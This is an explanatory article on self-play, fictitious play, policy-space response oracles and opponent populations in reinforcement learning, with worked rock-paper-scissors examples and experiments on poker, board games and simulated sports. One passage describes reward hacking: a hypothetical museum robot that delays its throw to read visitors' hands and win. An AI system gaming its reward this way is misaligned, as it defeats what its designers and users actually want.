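# Self-play and diverse opponents in reinforcement learning: how far they make policies robust, what they cost, and what they leave undecided about rewards

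## Self-play, populations of opponents and the reward they train on

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it practise against copies of itself. It has produced programs that beat world champions at the board game Go and the video game Dota 2. But programs trained this way can do well against ordinary opponents and still fail badly against one trained solely to beat them, as Czempin and Gleave (2022) describe in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. The common remedy is to train the program against many different opponents. That usually makes it harder to beat, but how much harder depends on the opponents. The extra training can take many times the computing power, and someone still has to decide what counts as success.

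Self-play is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A reward function, written R, computes this number from what happens. The agent chooses actions using its policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the designer specifies the outcome through R and lets training find the behaviour.

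Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Let R be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The game is then zero-sum, since whatever one player gains the other loses. A policy is three probabilities, one for each move. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, so the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper.

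### Why self-play can go round in circles

The simplest form of self-play freezes a copy of the current policy, trains a new policy until it beats the copy, then freezes the new policy and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent always plays rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Each agent wins every game against its predecessor, so the training scores indicate success in every round, even though the agent has returned to its original policy after three rounds.

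Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, attribute the problem to self-play's implicit assumption that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where each agent has a single rating and the difference between two agents' ratings determines how they fare against each other. Chess ratings work roughly like this. Self-play suits such games well, and better than practice against one fixed opponent, because an agent that far outclasses its opponent wins whatever it does and so learns nothing more, while a copy of itself always gives it a close game.

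In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, because each move beats one rival and loses to another by the same amount, so no move is strongest. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games consist of only one. An agent can therefore become much better at a game through self-play while still cycling through strategies in some part of it without improving there.

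*DiffFP* (2025), a paper on a training method for continuous control tasks such as driving, lists two hazards besides cycles, both of which arise even in transitive games: learning can settle in a local optimum, and the network may be unable to represent the policy it needs.

### Keeping the old opponents

An obvious fix is to keep the frozen copies and draw each new opponent at random from them. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a scheme of this type, intended to produce a policy that can consistently beat random older versions of itself. An agent that has switched to scissors still meets older copies that play rock, and it loses to them if it has forgotten how to beat rock.

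Suppose the pool of opponents holds rock and paper in equal numbers, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against this pool, paper averages 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5. Paper is therefore the best response, even though it always loses to scissors. Further practice against the same pool cannot expose this weakness, because nothing in the pool plays scissors. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would also think rock was simply worse than paper. Balduzzi and colleagues draw the general lesson that a finite set of agents can never rule out the possibility that an agent that seems merely weak may be part of a cycle involving agents not yet seen.

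If the agent keeps adding its own policies to the pool, paper becomes more common until scissors is the best response, so the missing move does appear. A second fault remains, because the final agent is just the latest policy, which plays a single move that another move always beats.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, deals with this by keeping the average of a player's choices instead of the last one. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's average play so far. Self-play against past versions is closely related, and *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training for the strategy game StarCraft II, treats it as fictitious play carried out by sampling. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) distinguishes the algorithms in this family by how each produces its next strategy and by whether the current strategy or the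 average one should converge.

Suppose both players follow the procedure in rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock and repeating their current move whenever two replies are equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and scissors 15 times, and each later run is three rounds longer than the one before. The players keep switching moves, but the share of each move in their record settles. After 4 rounds the record is one rock and three papers, and an opponent who always played scissors would gain an average of 0.5 a game against a player drawing moves at random from that record. After 10 rounds the best reply to the record gains 0.3. After 46 rounds, with 10 rocks, 15 papers and 21 scissors, it gains 6/46, or about 0.13.

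The averages are approaching one third for each move, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) prove that the averages also converge to equilibrium, while the moves keep cycling, in a large family of games built on the rock-paper-scissors pattern, provided both players start alike.

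Fictitious play converges slowly. In the example above, the k-th streak of identical moves ends after roughly 1.5k² rounds. By then the best reply would have come out k points ahead, a gain of about 2/(3k) per game, so cutting that gain to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct a sequence of games in which the rate gets worse without limit. In their game with 20 moves per player, cutting the gain to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

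In real games, nobody can list every policy and pick the best, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) uses learning to approximate both halves of the procedure. Reinforcement learning approximates the best response, and a second learner approximates the average by imitating the agent's own recorded behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, the exact best response compares all three moves, so scissors is bound to turn up eventually. A neural network, however, improves by small changes to what it already does, and every opponent in its history descends from the same starting point. If those changes never produce a particular style of play, the agent never practises against it.

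### Populations

A population is a set of different policies that serve as opponents or partners during training. It is meant to include strategies that a single agent's history would leave out. Czempin and Gleave use one of the simplest designs, in which n opponents have the same network structure and objective and differ only in the random numbers that initialise them. Training alternates between the main agent and the opponents. Each receives the same amount of practice, so the total is n + 1 times that of the main agent alone.

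Other designs choose the opponents more deliberately. Policy-space response oracles grow the population by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of its current members, and league training includes agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Definitions of self-play vary. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes population methods, but here the term means only training an agent against current or past copies of itself.

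*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, says only that a diverse set of opponents can potentially make a policy more robust. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this on Colonel Blotto, a highly non-transitive game in which two players secretly divide their coins (ten each in this experiment) among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area takes it. They gave self-play and three population methods the same number of training steps, and the final self-play agent did worst. But when they entered all the agents that self-play had produced during training, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. In a continuous version of Blotto, the collection still came last, but by a smaller margin. Some of a population's advantage therefore comes from keeping old agents. The count of training steps also excludes the computation needed to play the agents against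 one another to see who beats whom, which grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, compared with equilibrium play. This is the gain used above to measure the progress of fictitious play. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

- An opponent who always plays paper beats the rock and loses to the scissors, and gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a game.
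- An opponent who always plays rock gains 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.
- An opponent who always plays scissors gains 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Mixing these replies averages their results, so no reply does better than always playing paper. Equilibrium play in this game is worth 0, so the exploitability is 0.3. Against a player who uses each move a third of the time, all three replies average 0, so the exploitability is 0.

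Published figures need care when compared, because authors calculate them differently. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, averages over the two players, which gives 0.3 when both use the policy above. Abernethy and colleagues use the duality gap, which adds the two players' values and would give 0.6.

An unexploitable policy is cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves equally cannot lose on average to any opponent, but cannot win on average either, even against one who always plays rock. The guarantee against losing also holds only in two-player zero-sum games. When players' interests partly coincide, as Murphy points out, a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than cooperation would. Exploitability is therefore a poor measure of a policy when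 the other agents are partners or other road users.

### Two objectives and one reward function

Let J(π, o) be the expected total of R when policy π plays opponent o. Training against a population and guarding against the worst opponent are different problems, and the pool of rock and paper shows that their solutions can differ greatly.

| | Best average score against a population | Best score against the worst possible opponent |
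|---|---|---|
| What training maximises | (1/n) × [J(π, o₁) + … + J(π, oₙ)] | the lowest value of J(π, o) over every possible o |
| Solution when the pool is rock and paper | always paper | each move one third of the time |
| Its score against the pool | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its score against its worst opponent | −1 | 0 |

Adding scissors to the pool is not enough by itself to produce a policy that nobody can exploit. Against an equal mixture of all three moves, every policy averages exactly 0, including always playing rock, so training on the average score does not favor the unexploitable policy. The weights on the opponents have to shift as the agent changes, as they do in fictitious play when one move becomes more common in the record of past play.

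Czempin and Gleave aim at the worst-case objective and approximate it by training against a population of opponents. They argue that a future attacker will learn in much the same way as the training opponents did, and so will probably resemble one of them. This is a conjecture about how attackers learn, and it is less likely to hold if an attacker uses a different method or trains for longer.

In both columns of the table, J depends on the same reward function R. A population changes whom the agent meets but not what it is rewarded for, except in systems that also let the reward evolve. This hardly matters in rock-paper-scissors, where the rules of the game supply R. Elsewhere, somebody has to do reward specification, the task of writing or learning a reward function whose maximisation gives the behaviour people want.

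Suppose a museum builds a robot hand to play rock-paper-scissors with visitors. The designers want a fair and entertaining game, and they set R to one point for each win. Training produces a policy that delays its throw for a fraction of a second, reads the visitor's hand through the camera and plays the winning move. This is reward hacking: the policy scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. More varied opponents would not fix this, because the late throw works on all of them. The policy does very well by the worst-case measure, since no visitor who throws on time can beat it. The fix is to change R, for instance by adding a penalty for late throws.

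### Three meanings of robustness

Authors use the word "robust" for at least three kinds of strength, and an agent can have one without the others. The agent that learned to play only paper is strong against known opponents, averaging 0.5 a game against the rock and paper it faced in training. It may also be strong against ordinary opponents it has never met. If they choose rock 45% of the time, paper 35% and scissors 20%, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a game. But the agent is weak against a new adversary trained only to beat it, after its own training has ended. That adversary wins every game once it learns to play scissors.

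Experiments often test a policy against unfamiliar opponents but not against opponents trained specifically to beat it. Czempin and Gleave point to earlier work that trained agents against populations of adversaries, then tested them against adversaries from other training runs. Those adversaries were unfamiliar but had not been trained against the agent being tested. Czempin and Gleave use a harder test, training new adversaries from scratch against each finished policy.

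Ding and three colleagues did the same with six two-player video games. In *Boxing*, self-play sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner and avoided all contact. Ding judges this a passable policy against average players, who may never work out how to reach the agent. A freshly trained adversary learned to reach it, and the adversary's reward climbed to about 99 a game. The adversary earned about 94 against agents from fictitious self-play and about 67 against agents from policy-space response oracles, so neither training against past policies nor training against a population offered much protection. The method that was hardest to exploit used no population. It estimates a table of payoffs for each situation in the game and computes the table's equilibrium, and the adversary's reward against it never rose above −90. In *Slime Volley*, a simple volleyball game, even plain self-play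 was hard to exploit. The adversary's reward against it reached only −0.1, compared with 0.3 against fictitious self-play.

These games are symmetric, so a best response would at least break even, because it could copy its victim. A result of −90 therefore means that the adversary failed to learn how to win, and a better one might still succeed. Ding's group trained the adversaries for five times as long on five of the games, and the group's equilibrium-based agents remained hard to exploit in four of them. In the fifth, the basketball game *Double Dunk*, the longer training exposed a weakness. A trained adversary can prove that a policy is exploitable and gives a lower bound on how exploitable it is. Finding the exact amount requires a game small enough for a computer to work out the best response in full.

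## Card and board games: measuring exploitability exactly

Fixing one player's policy turns a game into a decision problem for the other player alone. If the game is small, a computer can solve this problem exactly to find the best response. It works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the best action for each information state, which is everything a player knows when making a decision. Leduc poker, the usual test game in this research, has only 936 information states. Its deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first of two rounds of betting.

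The rules of these games also define the reward function, usually as chips won or a point for a win, so the main thing left to study is the choice of training opponents.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. The method keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

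1. Play each policy of one player against each policy of the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move means choosing a policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player, such as the Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
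4. Add the new policies to the populations and return to the first step.

The mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game when no new policy can gain anything against them. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each begin with a population of only rock.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
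| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | each one third of the time | none does better than a draw | 0 |

The loop finds the equilibrium as soon as it has added the two missing moves, whereas fictitious play was still exploitable by 0.13 after 46 rounds. Exploitability does not fall with every added move, and it stays at 1 when the loop adds paper. Lanctot and colleagues start their populations with a policy that acts at random, but in rock-paper-scissors that policy is already the equilibrium, so there would be nothing left to learn.

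PSRO generalises double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. Double oracle computes an exact best response to the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, whereas PSRO learns an approximate best response and lets the designer choose a different mixture to respond to. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the simplest form of self-play, and spreading it equally over all earlier policies gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that an agent trained only against equilibrium mixtures gets no practice in parts of the game that those mixtures never reach, so they guarantee every policy in the population a minimum share of the training games.

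They tested PSRO on Leduc poker against neural fictitious self-play, Heinrich and Silver's method for approximating fictitious play with two learners. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended lower. They think this is probably because PSRO picks one policy at the start of a hand and follows it to the end, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to mix its actions at every decision. However, PSRO scored higher against fixed opponents, including one that played at random. On this evidence, training against a population made the agent better at exploiting weak play but easier for a perfect opponent to beat.

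### How many opponents are enough

Rock-paper-scissors needs all three moves in the population because its only equilibrium uses all three. Listing every strategy is impractical in a larger game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that PSRO does not always need far fewer, even when a simple equilibrium exists.

In one of their games, two players each pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1, so one policy is enough to play perfectly. But the best response to an opponent who picks 41 is 42, because of the double score, so the highest number in double oracle's population rises by only one each round. The players enter their numbers as k binary digits, one digit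 per move, so k moves allow 2ᵏ numbers. With 20 moves there are about a million numbers, and from a random start double oracle needs at least 350,000 rounds on average.

The paper contains five such theorems. In each, the number of rounds grows exponentially with k although the game itself stays compact, but their assumptions differ. In the table, "worst case" means the proof uses whichever option makes the algorithm slowest. In a tree-shaped game, two different sequences of moves never lead to the same position.

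| Game | Starting policies | Choice between equally good options | Error up to which the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, position visible to both players, every equilibrium mixes exponentially many policies | any | any | exponentially small |
| Zero-sum, position hidden (the number game above) | random | no ties arise | constant |
| Zero-sum, position visible | random | worst case for best responses | constant |
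| Not zero-sum, tree-shaped, position partly hidden | worst case | worst case for equilibria | proportional to 1/k |
| Zero-sum, tree-shaped, position visible | worst case | worst case for both | proportional to 1/k |

The theorem in the top row is the mildest, since double oracle quickly gets close to equilibrium in that game and takes exponentially long only to reach it exactly. All five theorems concern exact best responses. In the number game, a less precise learner could do better, because any higher number wins and it could skip many rounds by happening to pick a much higher one. The theorems are not evidence for self-play either, since it would also move up one number at a time in that game.

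Zhang and Sandholm also note that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play even in very large games. For at least two variants of double oracle, the number of rounds is guaranteed to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the game tree.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest why the games people play may need fewer opponents than the worst case. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of strategies of similar skill that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter each other. It narrows towards the tip because skill matters more than style among the best players, and towards the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone.

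The middle can be very wide. Suppose each player can send n bits through their moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, such a game contains strategies that produce it. One such pattern is a single cycle through all 2ⁿ. The players encode identification numbers in their opening moves, then steer the game to the result the pattern prescribes for that pair. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Sensible people wouldn't play these strategies, but a learning algorithm that starts from random moves begins much nearer to this region than a human player does.

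Whether a learner escapes such cycles can depend on the size of its population. One example is a game with rock, paper, scissors and a champion strategy that beats all three. Each round, the learner replaces one member of its population with a strategy that beats every current member. With only one member, it can cycle forever, as in simple self-play. If the population holds rock, paper and scissors, the learner must add the champion, because no other strategy beats all three.

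The general theorem applies to finite, symmetric, deterministic two-player zero-sum games whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer must beat every strategy in a lower one, and the number of strategies per layer must rise up to some level and then fall. If the population has a member above the largest layer, the learner reaches the top as long as the population is at least as large as the highest layer that any member occupies. If all members are below the largest layer, the population must be as large as that layer. An agent that starts out strong, for example because it has learned from human games, can therefore need fewer opponents.

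Real games do not divide into strict layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies more loosely. The strategies used in an equilibrium of the whole game form the first group. They remove these, find an equilibrium of the remaining strategies to get the second group, and repeat until none are left. They prove that if a population contains all of one group, any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger group. The theorem still assumes that the learner can find such a strategy.

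Neither theorem gives a designer a usable number, because measuring the widest layer requires searching the whole game tree, and anyone able to do that could solve the game directly.

To test the idea, the group used search programs of varying strength to generate about 1,000 agents for each of several board games, including some built to lose. A simple learner started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every game. The agents are a tiny sample of the possible strategies, which number more than 10⁵⁶⁷ even for tic-tac-toe, and agents built by search may differ from those that reinforcement learning would produce.

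Some games do not have this shape. In a purely transitive game, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, a purely cyclic game that Balduzzi and colleagues use as an example, no population size prevented cycling. Colonel Blotto gets wider towards the top, because stronger play requires mixing more and more strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues' experiment, in which self-play did worst, used Colonel Blotto, so it tested populations on a game where they can help more than usual.

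### Why a more diverse population can be no safer

A designer who cannot tell how many opponents are enough can still try to make them different. One reason to do so, according to *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021), is that a player in a non-transitive game needs different replies for different opponents. But the paper also points out that researchers have no consistent definition of diversity.

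Balduzzi and colleagues define diversity by how policies perform against one another. Each row of the payoff table lists one policy's results against every opponent, and the set of all mixtures of these rows is called the gamescape. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a second copy of scissors doesn't enlarge the gamescape, because the copy gets the same results as the original. Their algorithm, rectified Nash response, tries to enlarge the gamescape by training agents to do better against opponents they already beat and ignore those they lose to. It did best in their Blotto experiment.

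In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that a larger gamescape can leave a population more exploitable than a smaller one would. In their example, player two can play rock, paper or scissors, and player one also has a reinforced version of each. A reinforced move beats its ordinary version instead of drawing with it, and otherwise does the same as the ordinary move. Player one's population contains scissors, reinforced rock and reinforced paper, which player one can mix to guarantee an average of 0.2 points a game. Player two's population contains rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. Player one can now add one of two candidates.

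| Candidate | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average score player one can then guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rock half the time, reinforced rock half the time | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Reinforced scissors does better than ordinary scissors only against scissors, which player two's current population does not contain. Against that population the two get the same results, so adding reinforced scissors leaves the gamescape unchanged. The rock mixture gets new results, so a designer who wanted a larger gamescape would add it. But it is useless to player one, since reinforced rock does at least as well against every move. Reinforced scissors raises player one's guarantee to one third of a point, the most that player one can secure in this game.

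Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of a population's members can achieve. According to the theorem, enlarging a population's gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering its population exploitability in two-player zero-sum games where the opponent's population is held fixed. The proof is by counterexample, so it does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

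Yao and colleagues propose measuring diversity by what policies do instead of the results they get. When their version of PSRO trains a new policy, it adds a bonus for choosing actions that differ from those of every mixture the population can already produce. Widening the set of possible mixtures cannot raise population exploitability. They prove that the method reaches a Nash equilibrium if each round finds the optimal policy for this combined objective, but a neural network can only approximate that policy.

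In Leduc poker, Yao and colleagues' method reached lower exploitability than ordinary PSRO and two other variants, one of which was rectified Nash response. They also tested it on a version of the bidding game Goofspiel that was too large for them to calculate exploitability, where it won 62% of games on average against the same three algorithms. Rectified Nash response, which encourages diversity and did best in Blotto, lost to all the others in Goofspiel. It won only 39% of its games against ordinary PSRO, which has no diversity bonus. The best size for the new method's bonus varies from game to game, and Yao and colleagues offer no rule for setting it.

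### Sharing one network across a population

PSRO takes a lot of computation because training each new policy is a full reinforcement learning problem. Lanctot and colleagues point out that a policy trained from scratch may have to relearn much of the basic behaviour of earlier policies. To reduce this work, they chose the number of policies in advance and trained them all in parallel. This version is faster, but it follows the original procedure less closely because each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

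In 2022, Siqi Liu and five colleagues published neural population learning (NeuPL), which stores the whole population in a single network and uses an extra input to select which member the network plays as. Yao and colleagues class it among the methods that make each round of PSRO more efficient, because what one policy learns transfers quickly to the others. In poker, all the members could share what the network has learned about the strength of a hand and differ only in how they bet. But if the shared part of the network evaluates a situation wrongly, every member may make the same mistake, and practice within the population would be unlikely to reveal it.

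*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) presents a variant of PSRO that aims to reduce the amount of play needed.

### Ordinary policy gradients against PSRO

Much of this research assumed that standard reinforcement learning fails when trained by self-play in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Policy gradient methods adjust a network directly to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The versions in the study also limit the size of each adjustment and add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action random. In rock-paper-scissors, such a bonus counteracts the cycling of simple self-play.

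The study used five two-player games:

- Liar's dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns to raise a claim about all four or challenge the last one.
- Phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither player sees the other's moves. A player who tries an occupied square must choose another.
- Dark hex on a three-by-three board, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges, again without seeing the other's moves.
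- "Abrupt" versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex, in which trying an occupied square costs the player the turn.

These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, thousands of times as many as Leduc poker. Exploitability is still computable, but it takes some care. The program represents each player's policy as a list of probabilities, x for player one and y for player two, with an entry for every sequence of actions that the player might take. If A is the table of payoffs for each pair of sequences, the average result for player one is xᵀAy. Multiplying A by y gives the value of each of player one's sequences against this opponent, and working backwards through player one's decisions then gives the best response. The program does the same for player two and averages the two results:

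exploitability = ½ × [the highest value of x′ᵀAy over all x′ − the lowest value of xᵀAy′ over all y′]

Storing A would take too much memory, so the program generates its entries as it needs them. For the board games, it splits the work by the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. One calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods, each training one network by self-play to play both sides. The others were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play, a method based on counterfactual regret minimisation (which tracks how much better each untried action would have done) and R-NaD, a policy gradient method designed for such games. They ran each algorithm on each game with 50 settings, three times per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings ten more times with new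 random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and together they used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

The generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. It did poorly in phantom tic-tac-toe and both abrupt games, and in dark hex several of its settings reached an equilibrium on some seeds but not on others. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes did as well as the generic methods but usually did worse. Matches between the trained agents produced a similar ranking.

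Too small an entropy bonus may explain why earlier studies found policy gradients so weak. The best average results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. The best methods were still far from perfect. When the group checked its code against earlier work, one of the generic methods had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An algorithm that goes through the entire game on every pass reached about 0.0004, but it is impractical for large games.

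The study has several limits, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five games are closely related. The group expected PSRO to lose and did the tuning themselves, so they published every setting and result. They tested only the original PSRO and none of its dozens of variants, such as NeuPL and the diversity method of Yao and colleagues. The limit of 10 million steps also disadvantages PSRO, which has to divide its training among many policies. A run that adds 20 policies for each player averages 250,000 steps per policy. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

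The study removes one argument for using populations in larger games, that self-play cannot cope with hidden information, but it does not show that populations are useless there. On a three-by-three board, an agent that keeps some randomness in its moves will eventually try most plans. A surprise attack in StarCraft may take hundreds of coordinated actions, which random variation is much less likely to produce. A population that includes agents trained to find such attacks might therefore be worth training.

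### Big 2 and Stratego

A smaller experiment also favours simple self-play. Big 2 is a card game in which four players start with 13 cards each and race to get rid of them. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained agents with three kinds of opponent: the current policy, saved copies from earlier in the same run, and a fixed rule-based player called Smart. The reward was the game's score, in which the winner gains a point for every card left in the other players' hands and each loser loses a point for every card left in their own. Each agent trained on 320,000 games, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop.

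Patwa then played each agent against three copies of a scripted opponent, for 1,000 games per opponent. An agent as good as its opponents would win 25% of the time. The table gives the win rates of the agents trained with a policy gradient method.

| Opponents in training | Against random players | Against greedy players | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
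| Saved earlier copies | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent that trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than the one that had never played against it. Patwa suggests that games against a fixed opponent keep reaching the same few situations, while old copies use up training time on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit. The current policy, used as the opponent, always plays at about the agent's level. Patwa adds that the variety of a pool of old copies might still help with longer training.

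The advantage over saved copies is small. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 1,000 games per test, chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points. Training against the current policy also came out ahead against all three opponents when Patwa repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm, which is more persuasive. Patwa did not measure exploitability, and with four players a low value would not guarantee against losses. The experiment shows which training opponents gave better results against simple scripted players on a small budget, but not how the agents would do against someone looking for their weaknesses.

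Self-play has also succeeded in Stratego, a much larger game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Sokota, who also worked on the policy gradient study, combined self-play with search during the game to produce a program far stronger than the best human players. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier projects had spent millions without reaching top human level. Stratego is much too large to compute exploitability exactly, so even a program this strong could have a weakness that only an opponent trained against it would find.

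## Laser Tag and simulated fighters: populations tested by new attackers

When a game is too large to solve exactly, researchers usually look for weaknesses in a finished policy by training a new attacker against it. The attacker needs to play against the policy many times, but it doesn't need access to the policy's network.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this method on simulated robots that play two-player sports. Another research group had trained the robots by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps (each one observation followed by one action). Gleave's group trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of its victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning.

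### A blocker that never stands up

In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play succeeds 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker succeeds 86% of the time without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, which is enough to make the runner's policy output bad actions.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it observed, the group masked its view of the opponent, replacing the blocker's real position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each runner won.

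| | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runner | 53% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

Masking the runner makes it much worse against the normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary, so the two runners can't be ranked on a single scale of skill. This is surprising because the game looks transitive. Gleave and colleagues had expected simulated sports to be like real ones, where professionals reliably beat amateurs. They advise caution with self-play because that expectation failed.

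Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner, so the adversary must have found a weakness specific to this runner. In a penalty shootout, however, random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of games, which suggests that the victims in that game were weak against unfamiliar play in general.

The attack also has limits. In sumo, a humanoid loses if it falls over, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. Four-legged ant robots were harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues link this to the ants' simpler bodies, which give an adversary fewer joint positions it can use to confuse its victim.

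An obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beat it. This protected the victim from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced another adversary that won by physically getting in the way. Czempin and Gleave point out that retraining also made the victim worse against its normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues were more hopeful, suggesting that repeated rounds of retraining might protect against a range of attacks because the new adversary had to use a different tactic.

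### Populations in Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave suspected that the retrained victims had faced too few kinds of adversary, so they tried population training in two games much simpler than humanoid sports.

In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid with obstacles and tag each other with a beam of light. Each tag gives the tagger a point and takes one from the other player. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind.

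*Simple Push* has an aggressor, a defender and two landmarks. One landmark is the target and the other is a decoy, but only the defender knows which is which. The aggressor scores more when it is close to the target and the defender is far from it, and the defender receives the negative of that score. The aggressor has to work out the target by watching the defender, so the defender can mislead it.

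The original version of *Simple Push* was too simple to attack, and no adversary did better than an ordinary opponent. Czempin and Gleave therefore added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but an adversary could use them to confuse its victim. The attack worked with 50 signals but failed with 10.

The group trained five victims with each training method, using different random seeds, and attacked each victim with three separately trained adversaries. Victims trained for 25 million steps and adversaries for 50 million, so that the experiment would also show what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

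Policies trained by self-play were vulnerable to new adversaries in both games. In *Laser Tag*, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore them, although some policies were hard to beat. In *Simple Push*, an adversary playing as defender earned almost twice the normal score after 25 million steps. An adversary playing as aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match the normal score, so the researchers concentrated on making aggressors more robust.

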